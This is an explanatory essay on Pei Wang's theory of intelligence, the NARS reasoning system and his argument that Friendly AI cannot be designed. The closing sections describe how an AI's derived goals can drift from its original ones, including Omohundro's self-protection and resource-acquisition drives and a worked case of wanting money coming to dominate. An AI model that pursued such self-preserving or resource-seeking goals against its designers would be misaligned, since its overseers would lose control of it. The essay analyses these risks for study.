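# Pei Wang: his theory of intelligence, the NARS project and his case against Friendly AI

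## Pei Wang and his definition of intelligence

Pei Wang is a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia. Since the 1980s he has worked on a general theory of intelligence and on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, a program that puts the theory into practice. Both start from his definition of intelligence, which *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) gives as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, a system shows intelligence when it uses its past experience as well as it can despite having too little knowledge and time. Its intelligence does not depend on how many hard problems it solves or how human it seems.

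The definition matters for AI safety because it affects how far engineers can control a system. They can examine a conventional program before they release it, since its behaviour follows from its design. A system that adapts in Wang's sense acquires most of its beliefs, skills and goals after it starts running, and later experience may change any of them. In the technical-report version of *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang says that safety debates must distinguish these two kinds of system and that regulators should treat them differently. He has used similar reasoning against Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme of designing an AI whose beneficial goals stay stable as it modifies itself. That case would be much weaker if Wang's definition were only a preference about words.

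### From Peking University to the AGI conferences

Wang wrote his 1986 master's thesis at Peking University on a reasoning system that could handle uncertainty, and he taught computer science there until 1991. He then moved to Indiana University to work with Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he helped translate into Chinese. Hofstadter supervised his doctorate, and the 1995 dissertation described NARS at length. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists short spells at several software firms before he joined Intelligenesis, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's company, as an engineer in 1998. He became its director of artificial intelligence the next year and stayed on as director of research at the company, renamed Webmind, until April 2001. He moved to Temple that July and still teaches there. His most recent books are a second edition of his treatise on the logic of NARS (2025) and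 a Chinese monograph on the theory of intelligence (2026).

For much of this time mainstream AI researchers regarded "thinking machines" as a slightly disreputable subject. Wang helped to give the old ambition a new name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some institutions. AGI means a system meant to handle problems in general rather than one fixed task, and Wang adds that it must follow roughly the same principles as the human mind. He and Goertzel edited *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007. The first AGI conference met in Memphis in March 2008, and Wang co-chaired its programme committee and co-edited the proceedings. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* (JAGI) published a paper of his in its first volume in 2009 and his article on definitions in 2019. Since 2007 he has also kept a web page for newcomers, "Artificial General Intelligence — A Gentle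 Introduction". His annotated bibliography, *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, describes the page as a survey of the field's theoretical problems and representative answers to them.

### What "insufficient" means

Wang calls the second half of the definition the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR). Under this assumption, a system must be finite, work in real time and be open to new tasks and information.

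A person cooking dinner for friends illustrates what Wang means by finitude, working in real time and openness. The cook is finite, with two hands, four burners and an ordinary memory. This sounds trivial, but Wang points out that most traditional theoretical models ignore it. A finite system has to manage its resources. Working in real time means that new tasks can turn up at any moment, even when the system is busy, as when the phone rings while the onions are browning. It also means that an answer loses value as it gets later. If the guests are due at seven, a decent sauce at seven is better than a perfect one at nine. Then a guest mentions at the door that she can't eat nuts. An open system has to take in such news whatever its content, even if the news contradicts what it believed or calls for a skill it lacks.

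Wang relies on "insufficient" being a stronger word than "limited". Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which Wang acknowledges as an influence, describes agents that choose with limited time and information. A pocket calculator is also limited, but it has everything it needs for the sums it accepts. A system can be limited in this sense and simply reject problems outside its competence, which AIKR doesn't allow. Wang makes a related complaint about Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", the capacity to behave as successfully as the available information and computing power allow. In Russell's formal treatment, the agent selects a program from a given set, whereas a system under AIKR must put its procedures together as it runs, without knowing how much time it will get.

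Wang also uses "adaptation" in a narrower sense than usual. It happens within the life of one system, so the evolution of a species does not count. A system adapts when it adjusts its behaviour in the light of its experience, even if the future turns out so different from the past that the adjustment makes things worse. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which is called instinct in animals and computation in computers. He considers intelligence useful in environments that change, but not too fast. In a static environment a fixed procedure is simpler and more efficient, and in a chaotic one nothing works.

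Wang concludes from AIKR that no solution can be absolutely correct or optimal. Because future experience is unrestricted, it may refute any prediction, however well past experience supported it, and time pressure forces the system to skip possibilities it has identified as relevant. This seems right, and his later claims about safety build on it, but it applies to a system's beliefs and solutions, not necessarily to every part of the machine. In NARS, the inference rules and control routines are mostly built in, and experience changes only some of their parameters. Wang's definition does not settle whether a designer could put something that matters for safety into that fixed layer.

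### Four criteria and five ways of resembling a mind

To defend his definition against its rivals, Wang first distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word, while a working definition prescribes a use and sets the goal of a research project. "What AI researchers do" is a good dictionary definition of AI, and it helps a journal editor decide whether a submission belongs. It would fail as a working definition because it gives no guidance to someone trying to build an AI system.

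Wang judges working definitions by four requirements he borrows from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950 to define probability. The definition should resemble common usage, so it must apply to a normal human being, allow for intelligent animals and aliens, and exclude a program that sorts lists. It should be exact, so it can't rely on equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". It should be fruitful, meaning that it guides design decisions and helps with existing problems. It should also be simple. These requirements conflict with one another, and Wang admits that researchers weigh them subjectively.

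He then sorts existing approaches by how they want a computer to resemble a person. He describes any agent by three sequences over its lifetime: percepts *P* (input), internal states *S*, and actions *A* (output). Lowercase letters stand for a single percept or action.

| Approach | What computer and human must share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | *P*, *S* and *A* | Detailed brain modelling |
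| Behaviour | *P* and *A* | The Turing test |
| Capability | Some pairs of problem *p* and solution *a* | Machines that can do human jobs |
| Function | The mapping *f* in *a* = *f*(*p*) | Separate work on planning, learning or vision |
| Principle | The mapping *F* in *A* = *F*(*P*) | Theories of rational agents, NARS among them |

Wang objects that defining intelligence by structure or behaviour ties it too closely to human beings. A machine may not need a brain's structure to think, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. An intelligent extraterrestrial would fail the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and Turing offered the test as a sufficient condition of thinking, not a necessary one. In Wang's view, defining intelligence by capability is difficult because someone has to say which problems need intelligence. If they are the problems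 that only people can solve, each success removes one from the list, and AI becomes whatever machines can't yet do. He also argues that defining intelligence by functions fragments the field, because specialists define learning, planning and perception separately, on assumptions that do not fit together, and then can't assemble the parts into a mind.

The remaining option is to define intelligence by principle. In the table, *F* maps a whole history of experience to a whole history of action, while *f* maps one problem to one answer. A machine's actions should therefore depend on its experience in the same way that our actions depend on our experience, so a machine whose experience has been nothing like ours should not act like us. This lets Wang treat people, animals and computers as cases of the same thing, and gives him a single standard for designing every part of NARS.

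Critics call the search for a few neat laws of thought "physics envy", and Wang accepts that most people will stay unconvinced until someone builds a system on a definition like his and others recognise it as intelligent. In Carnap's terms, his case rests heavily on fruitfulness, which argument alone can't establish. He also says that none of the rival definitions is wrong. This is a large concession in the safety debate, because conclusions drawn from "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" apply only to systems that fit that description, and someone still has to show that a given AI does.

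Defining intelligence by principle also shapes Wang's view of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human intelligence. He grants that machines may well overtake us, perhaps inevitably, if intelligence is measured by the problems a system can solve. But if intelligence is a set of principles, whoever builds an intelligent machine already understands them, so the machine "remain[s] comprehensible" even though it may be more powerful than its makers at particular tasks. In his view, a being that ran on principles wholly beyond us would be an artificial god, and he sees no use in discussing one. This is the least persuasive part of the article. People can understand how a system learns without being able to predict what it will learn, and on Wang's own account its behaviour depends on experience that no designer controls. AI could also be dangerous without new principles of thought, because the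 greater power at particular tasks that he grants could be enough.

### Why AIXI does not count

Wang's definition contrasts most sharply with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI also belongs to the "principle" family, so the contrast shows how much Wang's definition depends on AIKR.

AIXI gets its predictions from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Given a string of data *x*, Solomonoff induction considers every program *p* that makes a universal computer print something beginning with *x*. Each program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), where ℓ(*p*) is its length in bits, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight. The sum of these weights, *M*(*x*), measures how probable *x* is under this method, and the probability that the next symbol will be *b* is essentially *M*(*xb*)/*M*(*x*). AIXI adds actions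 and rewards. At each step it calculates the expected total reward of every possible course of action under the weighted mixture of programs, and takes the best. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce the required output.

Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and in their 2007 paper they call adding resource limits to such a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people do not ordinarily call it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. AIXI does essentially that. It is not finite, and it does not work in real time, because it ignores how long an answer takes. It is less clear whether AIXI is open. It accepts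 any data, but it starts with every computable hypothesis, so it never meets a situation for which it has no hypothesis. Wang criticizes AIXI without naming Solomonoff induction, but his point about resources applies directly to both.

Wang also objects to how AIXI treats the environment. AIXI assumes that a computable probability distribution describes the world, and Wang takes this to mean that the agent's actions can change its rewards but never the environment itself. Put that way, the objection fails, because the fixed distribution in Hutter's model is a law that determines what follows from what. It can describe a world in which the agent knocks down a wall and the wall stays down. Wang has a stronger case when he doubts that a reasoner has such a complete description to work with. Different generalisations about the same world need not be equivalent, and a finite system has to choose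 among them.

None of this makes AIXI a mistake, as Wang says himself. He admires the Legg–Hutter definition for its exactness and simplicity but faults it on similarity and fruitfulness. Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether scarcity is part of intelligence itself or an engineering constraint to be added afterwards.

### What other researchers made of it

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis had been collecting opinions on such questions for the AGI Sentinel Initiative (AGISI). Wang cites their 2018 survey for the finding that hundreds of definitions of intelligence exist. He says surveys are a way to obtain dictionary definitions. If most respondents endorsed his wording, that would be evidence that it is close to common usage, one of Carnap's four requirements. It would be little evidence of exactness, because people can agree with a sentence while understanding "adaptation" differently,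 and no evidence that the definition helps anyone build a machine.

Written criticism can go further, since a critic has to say what is wrong. The *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”* of JAGI (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) devotes a hundred pages to commentaries and a response by Wang. The contributors included Legg, François Chollet and Richard Sutton, so they were not just Wang's followers, but they were not a random sample of the field either. Kristinn Thórisson, one of the three editors, had written several papers with Wang, and his own piece, *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020), amends the definition without abandoning it.

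Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, found Wang's article thoughtful and well written, but the title of his commentary, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020), suggests that he preferred a wider definition. Wang had already responded to the general demand for breadth in his article. He argued that a concept that covers everything becomes trivial, and that the five approaches in his table are really separate research fields that share a name for historical reasons. He compared them to the views of Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, where the same mountain looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wang's definition gives a single project the one aim it needs, while a profession needs a label under which people with different aims can publish and teach. As a boundary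 for the whole profession, his definition would exclude much useful work, and he says himself that he does not expect a consensus soon.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020) made a more pointed criticism in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*. They think the definition captures many key components of intelligence but, according to the abstract, they want task success to play "a slightly larger role". That would bring the definition closer to the way we talk about clever animals and human experts. The suggestion is modest, but it concerns the clause that defines adaptation as trying to adapt. If a system can adjust, fail every time and still count as intelligent, it is hard to see what evidence an outside observer could use to dispute that it is intelligent.

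Wang's article offers a partial defence. Scores on a fixed set of problems work as a test for people because they start out with similar abilities, so the better solver is probably the better learner. This inference fails for computers because an engineer can build a machine that does well on an IQ test and can do or learn nothing else. Wang still holds that intelligence comes in degrees, but in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) he warns that being able to compare two things does not mean that one can measure them, since some pairs may have no order and there may be no natural unit. That is a fair warning about IQ scores for machines, but it does not remove Crosby and Shevlin's difficulty, because even a rough comparison needs some record of what each system achieved and what experience it had beforehand.

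The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport was the least accommodating of these critics. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) objects that Wang promises to define artificial intelligence but defines only intelligence. Wang had said that the word "artificial" raises no big issue; Rapaport answers that philosophers have argued for decades over whether an artificial mind could be a real one. He proposes defining AI as "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition is computable. He counts belief, emotion, language and perception, among other things, as cognition. In his article, Wang rejects definitions built from such terms because the terms are as vague as "intelligence". Rapaport is content to let research sharpen them, and the fragmentation that troubles Wang does not worry him much, since mathematics and physics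 have advanced in pieces too.

Wang and Rapaport disagree mainly about algorithms. Wang contrasts intelligence with computation, yet NARS is a computer program. He addresses this tension by distinguishing the system's individual steps from how it solves a whole problem. Each step follows an algorithm, but the system combines the steps anew for each problem, depending on what it has learned and how much time it has. So no algorithm exists for that type of problem, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. Rapaport thinks Wang is arguing against the view that a computational mind would need one master algorithm, which he says nobody holds. He adds that AI has relied from the start on heuristics, which he defines as exact algorithms for a closely related problem whose solution is good enough for the original one.

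Rapaport has the stronger case on terminology. A program that changes with its inputs is still computing, and one can describe its entire run as a single computation over everything it has received. But Wang's argument still supports a narrower and more useful point. If he is right about how an adaptive system works, someone who wants to know how it will answer a certain kind of question won't find a fixed procedure to inspect, because the answer depends on the system's history and on the rules it uses to turn that history into beliefs.

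## How the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System reasons

NARS turns its history into beliefs using the rules of Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL). Wang describes the whole system in *Rigid Flexibility* (2006) and defines the logic formally in *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2013, with a second edition in 2025). *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2007) gives his reasons for wanting a new logic. It argues that AI took over three assumptions from mathematics: that an AI system must be an axiomatic system, that it must work as a Turing machine when it solves a problem, and that its words must get their meaning from a model.

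### Three assumptions from mathematics

An axiomatic system starts from a fixed set of true axioms, applies rules that never lead from truth to falsehood, and guarantees that its theorems do not contradict one another. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that every machine is such a system. Kurt Gödel had proved that a consistent system of this kind, if it can do arithmetic, leaves some true sentence unprovable. Lucas reasoned that because people can see that the sentence is true, no machine can match a mind. Wang replies that Lucas overlooked machines that are neither axiomatic nor arbitrary. Such a machine takes in knowledge as it runs, draws plausible conclusions that later evidence may overturn, and may hold contradictory beliefs without detecting the conflict. Gödel's proof doesn't apply to such beliefs. This is a good answer to Lucas, but the machine can no longer guarantee that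 its conclusions agree with one another.

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that starts in a fixed state, follows fixed rules and stops with an answer. This idea was central to Wang's dispute with Rapaport over algorithms, and the 2007 article adds a distinction between two senses of "problem". A mathematical problem such as sorting covers countless instances, and its solution is one procedure that works for all of them, whereas an everyday problem is a single occasion, such as getting a particular sofa up a particular staircase. NARS is built for the everyday kind. Wang concedes that the system's whole lifetime still amounts to one Turing computation. An overseer who kept every input and every random choice could therefore replay a run exactly, but could not predict the system's future answers.

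The third assumption concerns meaning. In the semantics that logicians inherited from Alfred Tarski, an interpretation links each symbol to something in the world, and "Tweety is yellow" is true if the thing called Tweety is yellow. A machine that only manipulates the symbols has no access to these links. John Searle illustrated this with his Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for shuffling Chinese characters and gives sensible answers without understanding a word. Wang accepts Searle's conclusion for systems with this kind of semantics, so he gives NARS a different kind. In his "experience-grounded semantics", the meaning of a term consists of its relations with other terms, as the system has encountered or derived them, and the truth of a statement is the degree to which the system's experience supports it.

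Meaning then varies from one system to the next, but it doesn't become arbitrary. Wang points out in *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience* (1998) that two systems that share an environment will have overlapping experience, and so similar but not identical opinions. Searle could still answer that an experience made of sentences is only more symbols. Wang says that the network can also include sensors and motor commands, although he admitted in 2007 that NARS had no human-like senses yet. In practice, a designer who uses the word "harm" in an instruction to NARS does not fix what "harm" will mean to it after a year of experience.

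### Counting evidence

The basic sentence of NAL is an inheritance statement such as "bird → flyer", read as "a bird is a kind of flyer". Its subject is the more specific term and its predicate the more general one. Each term has an *extension*, the more specific terms below it, and an *intension*, the more general terms above it. Later layers of the logic add sets, if-then statements, variables, time and actions.

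*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026), a paper by a colleague of Wang's at Temple, summarises how Wang measures evidence. Wang starts with an imaginary reasoner that knows a finite set of facts and all their consequences, so every statement is simply true or false for it. A real system has no such closed list, but the ideal case shows what would count for or against a statement. Sparrows, which are birds and fly, count in favour of "bird → flyer", and penguins count against it. Shared properties also count in its favour, such as the wings that both flyers and birds have.

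Let *w*⁺ be the amount of positive evidence, *w* the total amount, and *k* a constant that designers usually set to 1. The truth-value of a statement is then a pair of numbers, frequency and confidence:

*f* = *w*⁺ / *w*

*c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

Suppose a system has met ten birds and nine of them flew. The frequency is 0.90 and the confidence is 10/11, or 0.91. Confidence measures how stable the frequency is, not the probability that it is right. An eleventh bird will move the frequency to 10/11 (0.91) if it flies or 9/11 (0.82) if it doesn't, a range of 0.09, which is 1 − *c*. After a thousand birds, one more would hardly change the frequency, but no finite number of birds brings the confidence to 1, which is why no belief in NARS can become an axiom. A larger *k* makes the system more cautious. With *k* = 10 instead of 1, the same ten birds would give a confidence of only 0.5.

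Now a second source reports two other birds, one of which flew. The revision rule pools the evidence, giving ten positive cases in twelve, so the frequency drops to 0.83 and the confidence rises to 0.92. Confidence rises even though the sources disagree, because it depends only on the amount of evidence. Revision is legitimate only if the two sets of evidence do not overlap, since otherwise a system could raise its confidence in any statement by repeating it. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026), a paper on a programming language for NARS-type systems, shows sample output in which each conclusion carries a stamp listing the inputs behind it.

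In practice, NARS seldom computes truth-values by counting cases. Xu explains that they come from the input or from inference, and that the counting definition serves as a unit of measure. The default for an input statement is (1.0; 0.9), which is equivalent to nine positive cases and no negative ones when *k* is 1.

### From premises to conclusions

Most inference rules in NAL take two statements that share a term and link the other two terms. Deduction multiplies the frequencies, and its confidence is the product of all four numbers:

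*f* = *f*₁*f*₂

*c* = *f*₁*f*₂*c*₁*c*₂

From "robin is a bird" (1.0; 0.9) and "bird is a flyer" (0.9; 0.9), the system concludes "robin is a flyer" with frequency 0.9 and confidence 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Confidence falls as more premises are chained together, so a chain of ten statements, each at (1.0; 0.9), ends with a confidence of about 0.35. The formula for confidence includes the frequencies because a false premise supports no conclusion. If robins aren't fish, the fact that fish swim is no evidence that robins do. Oddly, confidence also drops to 0 when the second premise is the false one. If "bird is a fish" has frequency 0, the conclusion "robin is a fish" gets confidence 0, so this rule alone can't work out that robins are not fish.

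Induction and abduction rearrange the same pattern. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, gives examples in which every premise has the value (1.0; 0.9) and every conclusion has frequency 1.0:

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Robins are birds; birds are animals | Robins are animals | 0.81 |
| Induction | Tweety is a robin; Tweety is yellow | Robins are yellow | 0.45 |
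| Abduction | Tweety is yellow; goldfinches are yellow | Tweety is a goldfinch | 0.45 |

The lower figures come from treating Tweety, or yellowness, as at most one piece of evidence. Here it counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a case, which gives a confidence of 0.81/(0.81 + 1), or 0.45. With *k* = 1, a single induction cannot give a confidence above 0.5. Ten different yellow robins would supply 8.1 cases, and revision would raise the confidence to 0.89. NARS learns general beliefs this way, which is why Wang treats reasoning and learning as one process.

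David Hume argued that no number of yellow robins can guarantee the colour of the next one. Wang answers that conclusions in NAL are judged against past experience, not the future, so a truth-value summarises the past. It gives no reason to think the future will be similar, and Wang doesn't claim that it does, since on his definition a system can adapt well and still be wrong.

The same paper shows that revising a conclusion can also change the beliefs behind it. Through two deductions, the system has concluded that Tweety is an animal, with a truth-value of (1.0; 0.73). A new input then contradicts this conclusion with a truth-value of (0.0; 0.9). The pooled value is (0.23; 0.92), which is mostly negative. Further inference then lowers the frequency of the original inputs, from 1.0 to 0.93 for "birds are animals" and to 0.96 for "robins are birds". This takes time because each step considers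 only its two premises. The system can believe that Tweety is a robin and also that Tweety is a goldfinch until a later step uses both beliefs as premises.

### Attention and forgetting

The inference steps NARS takes depend on how it allocates its processing time. Its memory is a network of concepts, each holding the beliefs and tasks that concern one term. A task may be a judgment to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. In each working cycle, the system picks a concept, then a task and a belief within it, and applies whatever rules fit the pair. It picks at random, but items with higher priority are more likely to be chosen. It then adjusts the priorities according to how useful the items proved, and the results of the step become new tasks. In his dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, Wang (1995) calls this "controlled concurrency", and he has since compared it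 to the way an operating system shares a processor among programs.

NARS reports the best answer it has found to a question and keeps looking for a better one while the question has enough priority. If it has recently been reasoning about penguins, its first guess about whether Tweety flies may be based on what it knows about penguins. The system keeps concepts that help it summarise experience or finish tasks, and eventually forgets the rest.

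This arrangement suits a finite machine that must answer at any moment, but it limits what anyone can learn by inspecting the machine's memory. A belief with a confidence of 0.99 has no effect on a decision if the system doesn't select it in time. Wang says the reasoning is explainable "at least in principle". An engineer can trace a conclusion back to its premises afterwards, but predicting which premises the system will select is much harder.

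### The quarrel with Bayesianism

A Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to propositions. When it learns that *A* is true, it replaces the probability of every proposition *x* with *P*(*x*|*A*) = *P*(*x* and *A*)/*P*(*A*), which is called conditioning. In *The limitation of Bayesianism*, Wang (2004) argues that a reasoner needs more than a single probability for each belief if it has to revise its beliefs. He made the case at length in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993).

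Wang distinguishes explicit from implicit conditions. An explicit condition is the *A* in *P*(*x*|*A*). The implicit condition is all the background knowledge used to choose the initial probabilities, which can include statistics, hunches and facts about things the system has no word for. After that, the system can learn only by conditioning, which requires new evidence to be a definite yes or no about a proposition that is already on the system's list and had a probability above zero. So a Bayesian system can never learn some things that it could have started out knowing.

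Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of conditioning removes the first restriction. If the news puts the probability of *A* at *m*, the new probability of *x* is *m* × *P*(*x*|*A*) + (1 − *m*) × *P*(*x*|not *A*). But *m* then replaces the old probability of *A*. In the bird example, a report of one in two would lower the estimate from 0.9 to 0.5, because the number 0.9 does not record that it is based on ten birds. Wang calls this updating and distinguishes it from revision, which counts both old and new evidence.

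Bayesians already accept part of this. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey writes that conditioning on a proposition is right only if one now fully believes it and its relevance to everything else has not changed. Their best reply is that Wang has attached the probabilities to the wrong thing. A Bayesian can spread probability over all the possible values of the underlying frequency of flying birds, instead of giving one number to "this bird flies". The distribution is broad after ten birds and narrow after a thousand, so its width reflects the amount of evidence. Ordinary conditioning then pools the two samples correctly.

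NARS itself is close to this. Brady gives *e* = *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5 as the formula one NARS engine uses to decide whether to act. Substituting the definitions of *f* and *c* turns it into (*w*⁺ + *k*/2)/(*w* + *k*). A Bayesian would expect exactly this value after starting from a standard prior, the beta distribution, with *k*/2 imaginary successes and *k*/2 imaginary failures. For the ten birds it comes to 9.5/11, or 0.86. Wang's case against using a single number is sound, but it doesn't apply to Bayesians who use a whole distribution.

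The difficulty of representing ignorance is not a decisive objection to probability theory either. In NAL, a statement about which the system knows nothing has confidence 0. Norton (2011), a philosopher of science, also doubts that ordinary probabilities can represent ignorance. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, answers Norton by letting a reasoner hold a whole family of probability functions at once, which expresses ignorance without leaving probability theory.

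Wang's point about openness is harder to answer. A probability distribution over frequencies doesn't help when new evidence involves a concept missing from the reasoner's model, and conditioning doesn't provide a way to add one. Computing with full distributions over many connected propositions can also take far more time than a finite system has. One commenter on the LessWrong post *the trouble with bayes draft* defended Bayesianism as an answer to a different question: "if you were logically omniscient, how should you reason?" Wang objected to AIXI on the grounds that no real system is in that position. Bayesians can fairly reply that an ideal is still useful for catching errors, and that probability theory keeps a reasoner's judgments consistent in a way that NAL is not designed to.

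### A probabilistic cousin

Ben Goertzel, for whose company Wang once worked, began Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) as an attempt to capture the main ideas of NARS in a framework compatible with probability theory. PLN also gives each statement two numbers, a strength and a confidence. Unlike NAL, it gives every term a probability too, the chance that something picked at random is an instance of it. This lets PLN use base rates. When inferring whether a yellow bird is a goldfinch, it factors in how common goldfinches are, which NAL's abduction rule ignores. But someone or something has to supply the probabilities, and they depend on context. For example, cats are more common than hydrogen atoms in household conversation, but not in astrophysics.

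Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, compares the two systems when the term probabilities in PLN are highly uncertain. He multiplies strength by confidence and calls the product "power". For a deduction from premises at (0.6; 0.8) and (0.7; 0.9), both systems give 0.302. For induction with the same numbers, PLN gives 0.302 and NARS 0.301. The results are further apart in an example of abduction, at 0.084 against 0.118.

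However, the agreement depends on Goertzel setting *k* to 0.5 and using a different deduction formula for NARS from the one Xu gives as standard. With Xu's formula the NARS deduction comes to 0.13, and with *k* = 1 the induction falls to 0.20. Even in Goertzel's version, strength and confidence do not match when compared separately, and he reports that the systems differ greatly once PLN has reliable term probabilities. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that NAL approximates probability theory.

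### Wason's cards

Since people also work with too little knowledge and time, Wang expects a logic built for those conditions to make sense of some human "errors". In *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition*, Kilic and Wang (2015) say that NARS can account for several results that traditional standards of rationality cannot explain. One of them is the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In a common version, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and participants must choose which cards they need to turn over to see whether the rule is true.

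The textbook answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Many people choose A and 4 instead. In classical logic, turning over the 4 is useless because nothing on its back could break the rule. In NAL, a rule has a degree of support, and a vowel behind the 4 would add to that support. Someone who is used to judging how well rules hold in daily life therefore has a reason to turn it over.

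This explains why people pick the 4 but not why they leave out the 7. A vowel behind the 7 would be negative evidence, which counts just as much in NAL as positive evidence. Perhaps people attend to the even number because the rule mentions it, and priorities in NARS could produce the same effect, but then the explanation would be the control mechanism rather than the definition of evidence. The experimenter also asks about just four cards, a case where knowledge and time are sufficient and the classical answer is correct. Stenning and van Lambalgen look instead at how people interpret the conditional sentence, and they think psychologists need a broader range of evidence before settling on an explanation.

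### From a logic to a working system

Because NAL has exact definitions, a critic can calculate their consequences and find mistakes. Xu did this in July 2026, showing that a common way of writing "avoid being hurt" could lead a NARS to press a button that often hurts it. He traced the fault to an ambiguous negation and proposed a repair. The definitions also show that the design is at least coherent, since a machine can do without axioms, problem-specific procedures and an outside interpreter and still follow rules that an engineer can write down.

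It does not show that the system can do anything difficult. Truth in NAL is agreement with past experience, so an argument can be valid at every step and still reach an unhelpful conclusion. Wang does not expect learning in NARS to converge, and the control mechanism can miss a solution that follows from beliefs the system already has. Brady describes an agent that works out that it must pick up a key before unlocking a door, but warns that such planning may fail, depending on the number of cycles, the priorities of the concepts and the threshold for acting. The truth-value formulas cannot be used to calculate how often it would fail with a million beliefs competing for processing time.

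## Why Wang thinks Friendly AI cannot be designed, and the replies

Wang's case against Friendly AI starts from the fact that a NARS derives its goals in much the same way as its beliefs. Yudkowsky's programme assumes that an AI can stay "knowably stable in its goals" while it modifies itself. Wang thinks that no intelligent system could be stable in this way, and that good goals would not make even a stable system safe. "The self-organization of goals", part of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, explains how goals change, and *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) applies the explanation to Friendly AI.

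### How goals drift

Wang calls a goal *original* if someone gives it to the system and *derived* if the system produces it from its existing goals and beliefs. In people, hunger is original and the ambition to become a chef is derived. His argument against controlling an AI through its original goals runs as follows:

1. Original goals tend to be too complex to achieve in a single action. A system told "to serve people" has to derive many smaller goals first.
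2. It derives each smaller goal from a belief that achieving it will help with the larger one. Such beliefs only summarise past experience, so achieving the smaller goal may turn out to make the larger one impossible.
3. A finite system can't keep a complete record of which goal came from which, or consult the record whenever it acts. It also has good reason to keep some derived goals after the original goal has lapsed, since they may serve other purposes.
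4. The system therefore pursues derived goals independently. They compete with the original goals and may conflict with them, and no goal stays dominant for ever.
5. Even if designers could freeze the goals, the system would still act on incomplete knowledge. It could do harm out of ignorance while pursuing a good goal.

Wang concludes that no choice of original goals can guarantee safety. The goals a system develops depend largely on its experience, so the main way to make it safer is to control that experience. He calls this education, and it can't guarantee safety either.

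Wang uses the term *goal alienation* for cases where a derived goal persists independently of the goal it came from and may work against it. A miser, for example, may start saving for a comfortable old age and end up living in a cold flat because he can't bear to spend money. Wang builds on the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described the beginnings of this process as "functional autonomy". Wang doesn't regard goal alienation as a defect, and he thinks banning it would amount to banning intelligence. People enjoy music and games for their own sake, and many high achievers love their work more than the money or fame it brings.

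NARS has some protection against acting on every goal it derives. A new goal first adjusts the *desire-value* of an event, which measures how much the system wants that event. Like the truth-value of a belief, it consists of a frequency and a confidence, and it combines the reasons for and against the event. The system pursues only events with a high desire-value. It can still overlook a relevant goal, because it doesn't have time to consider all of them before each decision.

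Given AIKR, Wang's claims about mistaken beliefs and ignorance are hard to fault. His point about records proves less than he needs, because a finite system that can't remember the origin of every goal could still remember the origins of a few dangerous ones, or check its plans against a short list of forbidden results. Wang considers only the extreme alternative, a system that derives a goal only when it can prove the goal consistent with the original ones, and he says this would produce a conventional computer with no intelligence. A fallible check wouldn't have that drawback. It wouldn't give a guarantee either, so his conclusion about proof still holds, but designers may have more influence than he suggests. They might also keep an important goal active by having the fixed part of the machine issue it repeatedly, as the body does with hunger.

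### Keeping dangerous drives in check

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that an AI with almost any goal will develop the goals of protecting itself and acquiring resources, because both help with nearly everything. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang agrees that an AGI is very likely to derive these goals. But he says that everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs, and that other goals usually restrain them. He thinks the solution for both people and machines is to keep such goals from becoming dominant rather than to prevent them from forming.

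The arithmetic of NARS suggests that this would be difficult. Suppose a system has several original goals, each with a desire-value of (1.0; 0.9), and believes with the same strength that money would help with each of them. Each goal then provides, by the deduction rule, a reason to want money with a value of (1.0; 0.81). If the system pools these reasons as it pools evidence, three goals raise the confidence to 0.93, and ten raise it to 0.98. It would then want money more strongly than any of its original goals. Since the system resolves conflicts in favor of the goal with the higher desire-value, something useful for many goals has an advantage over each of them.

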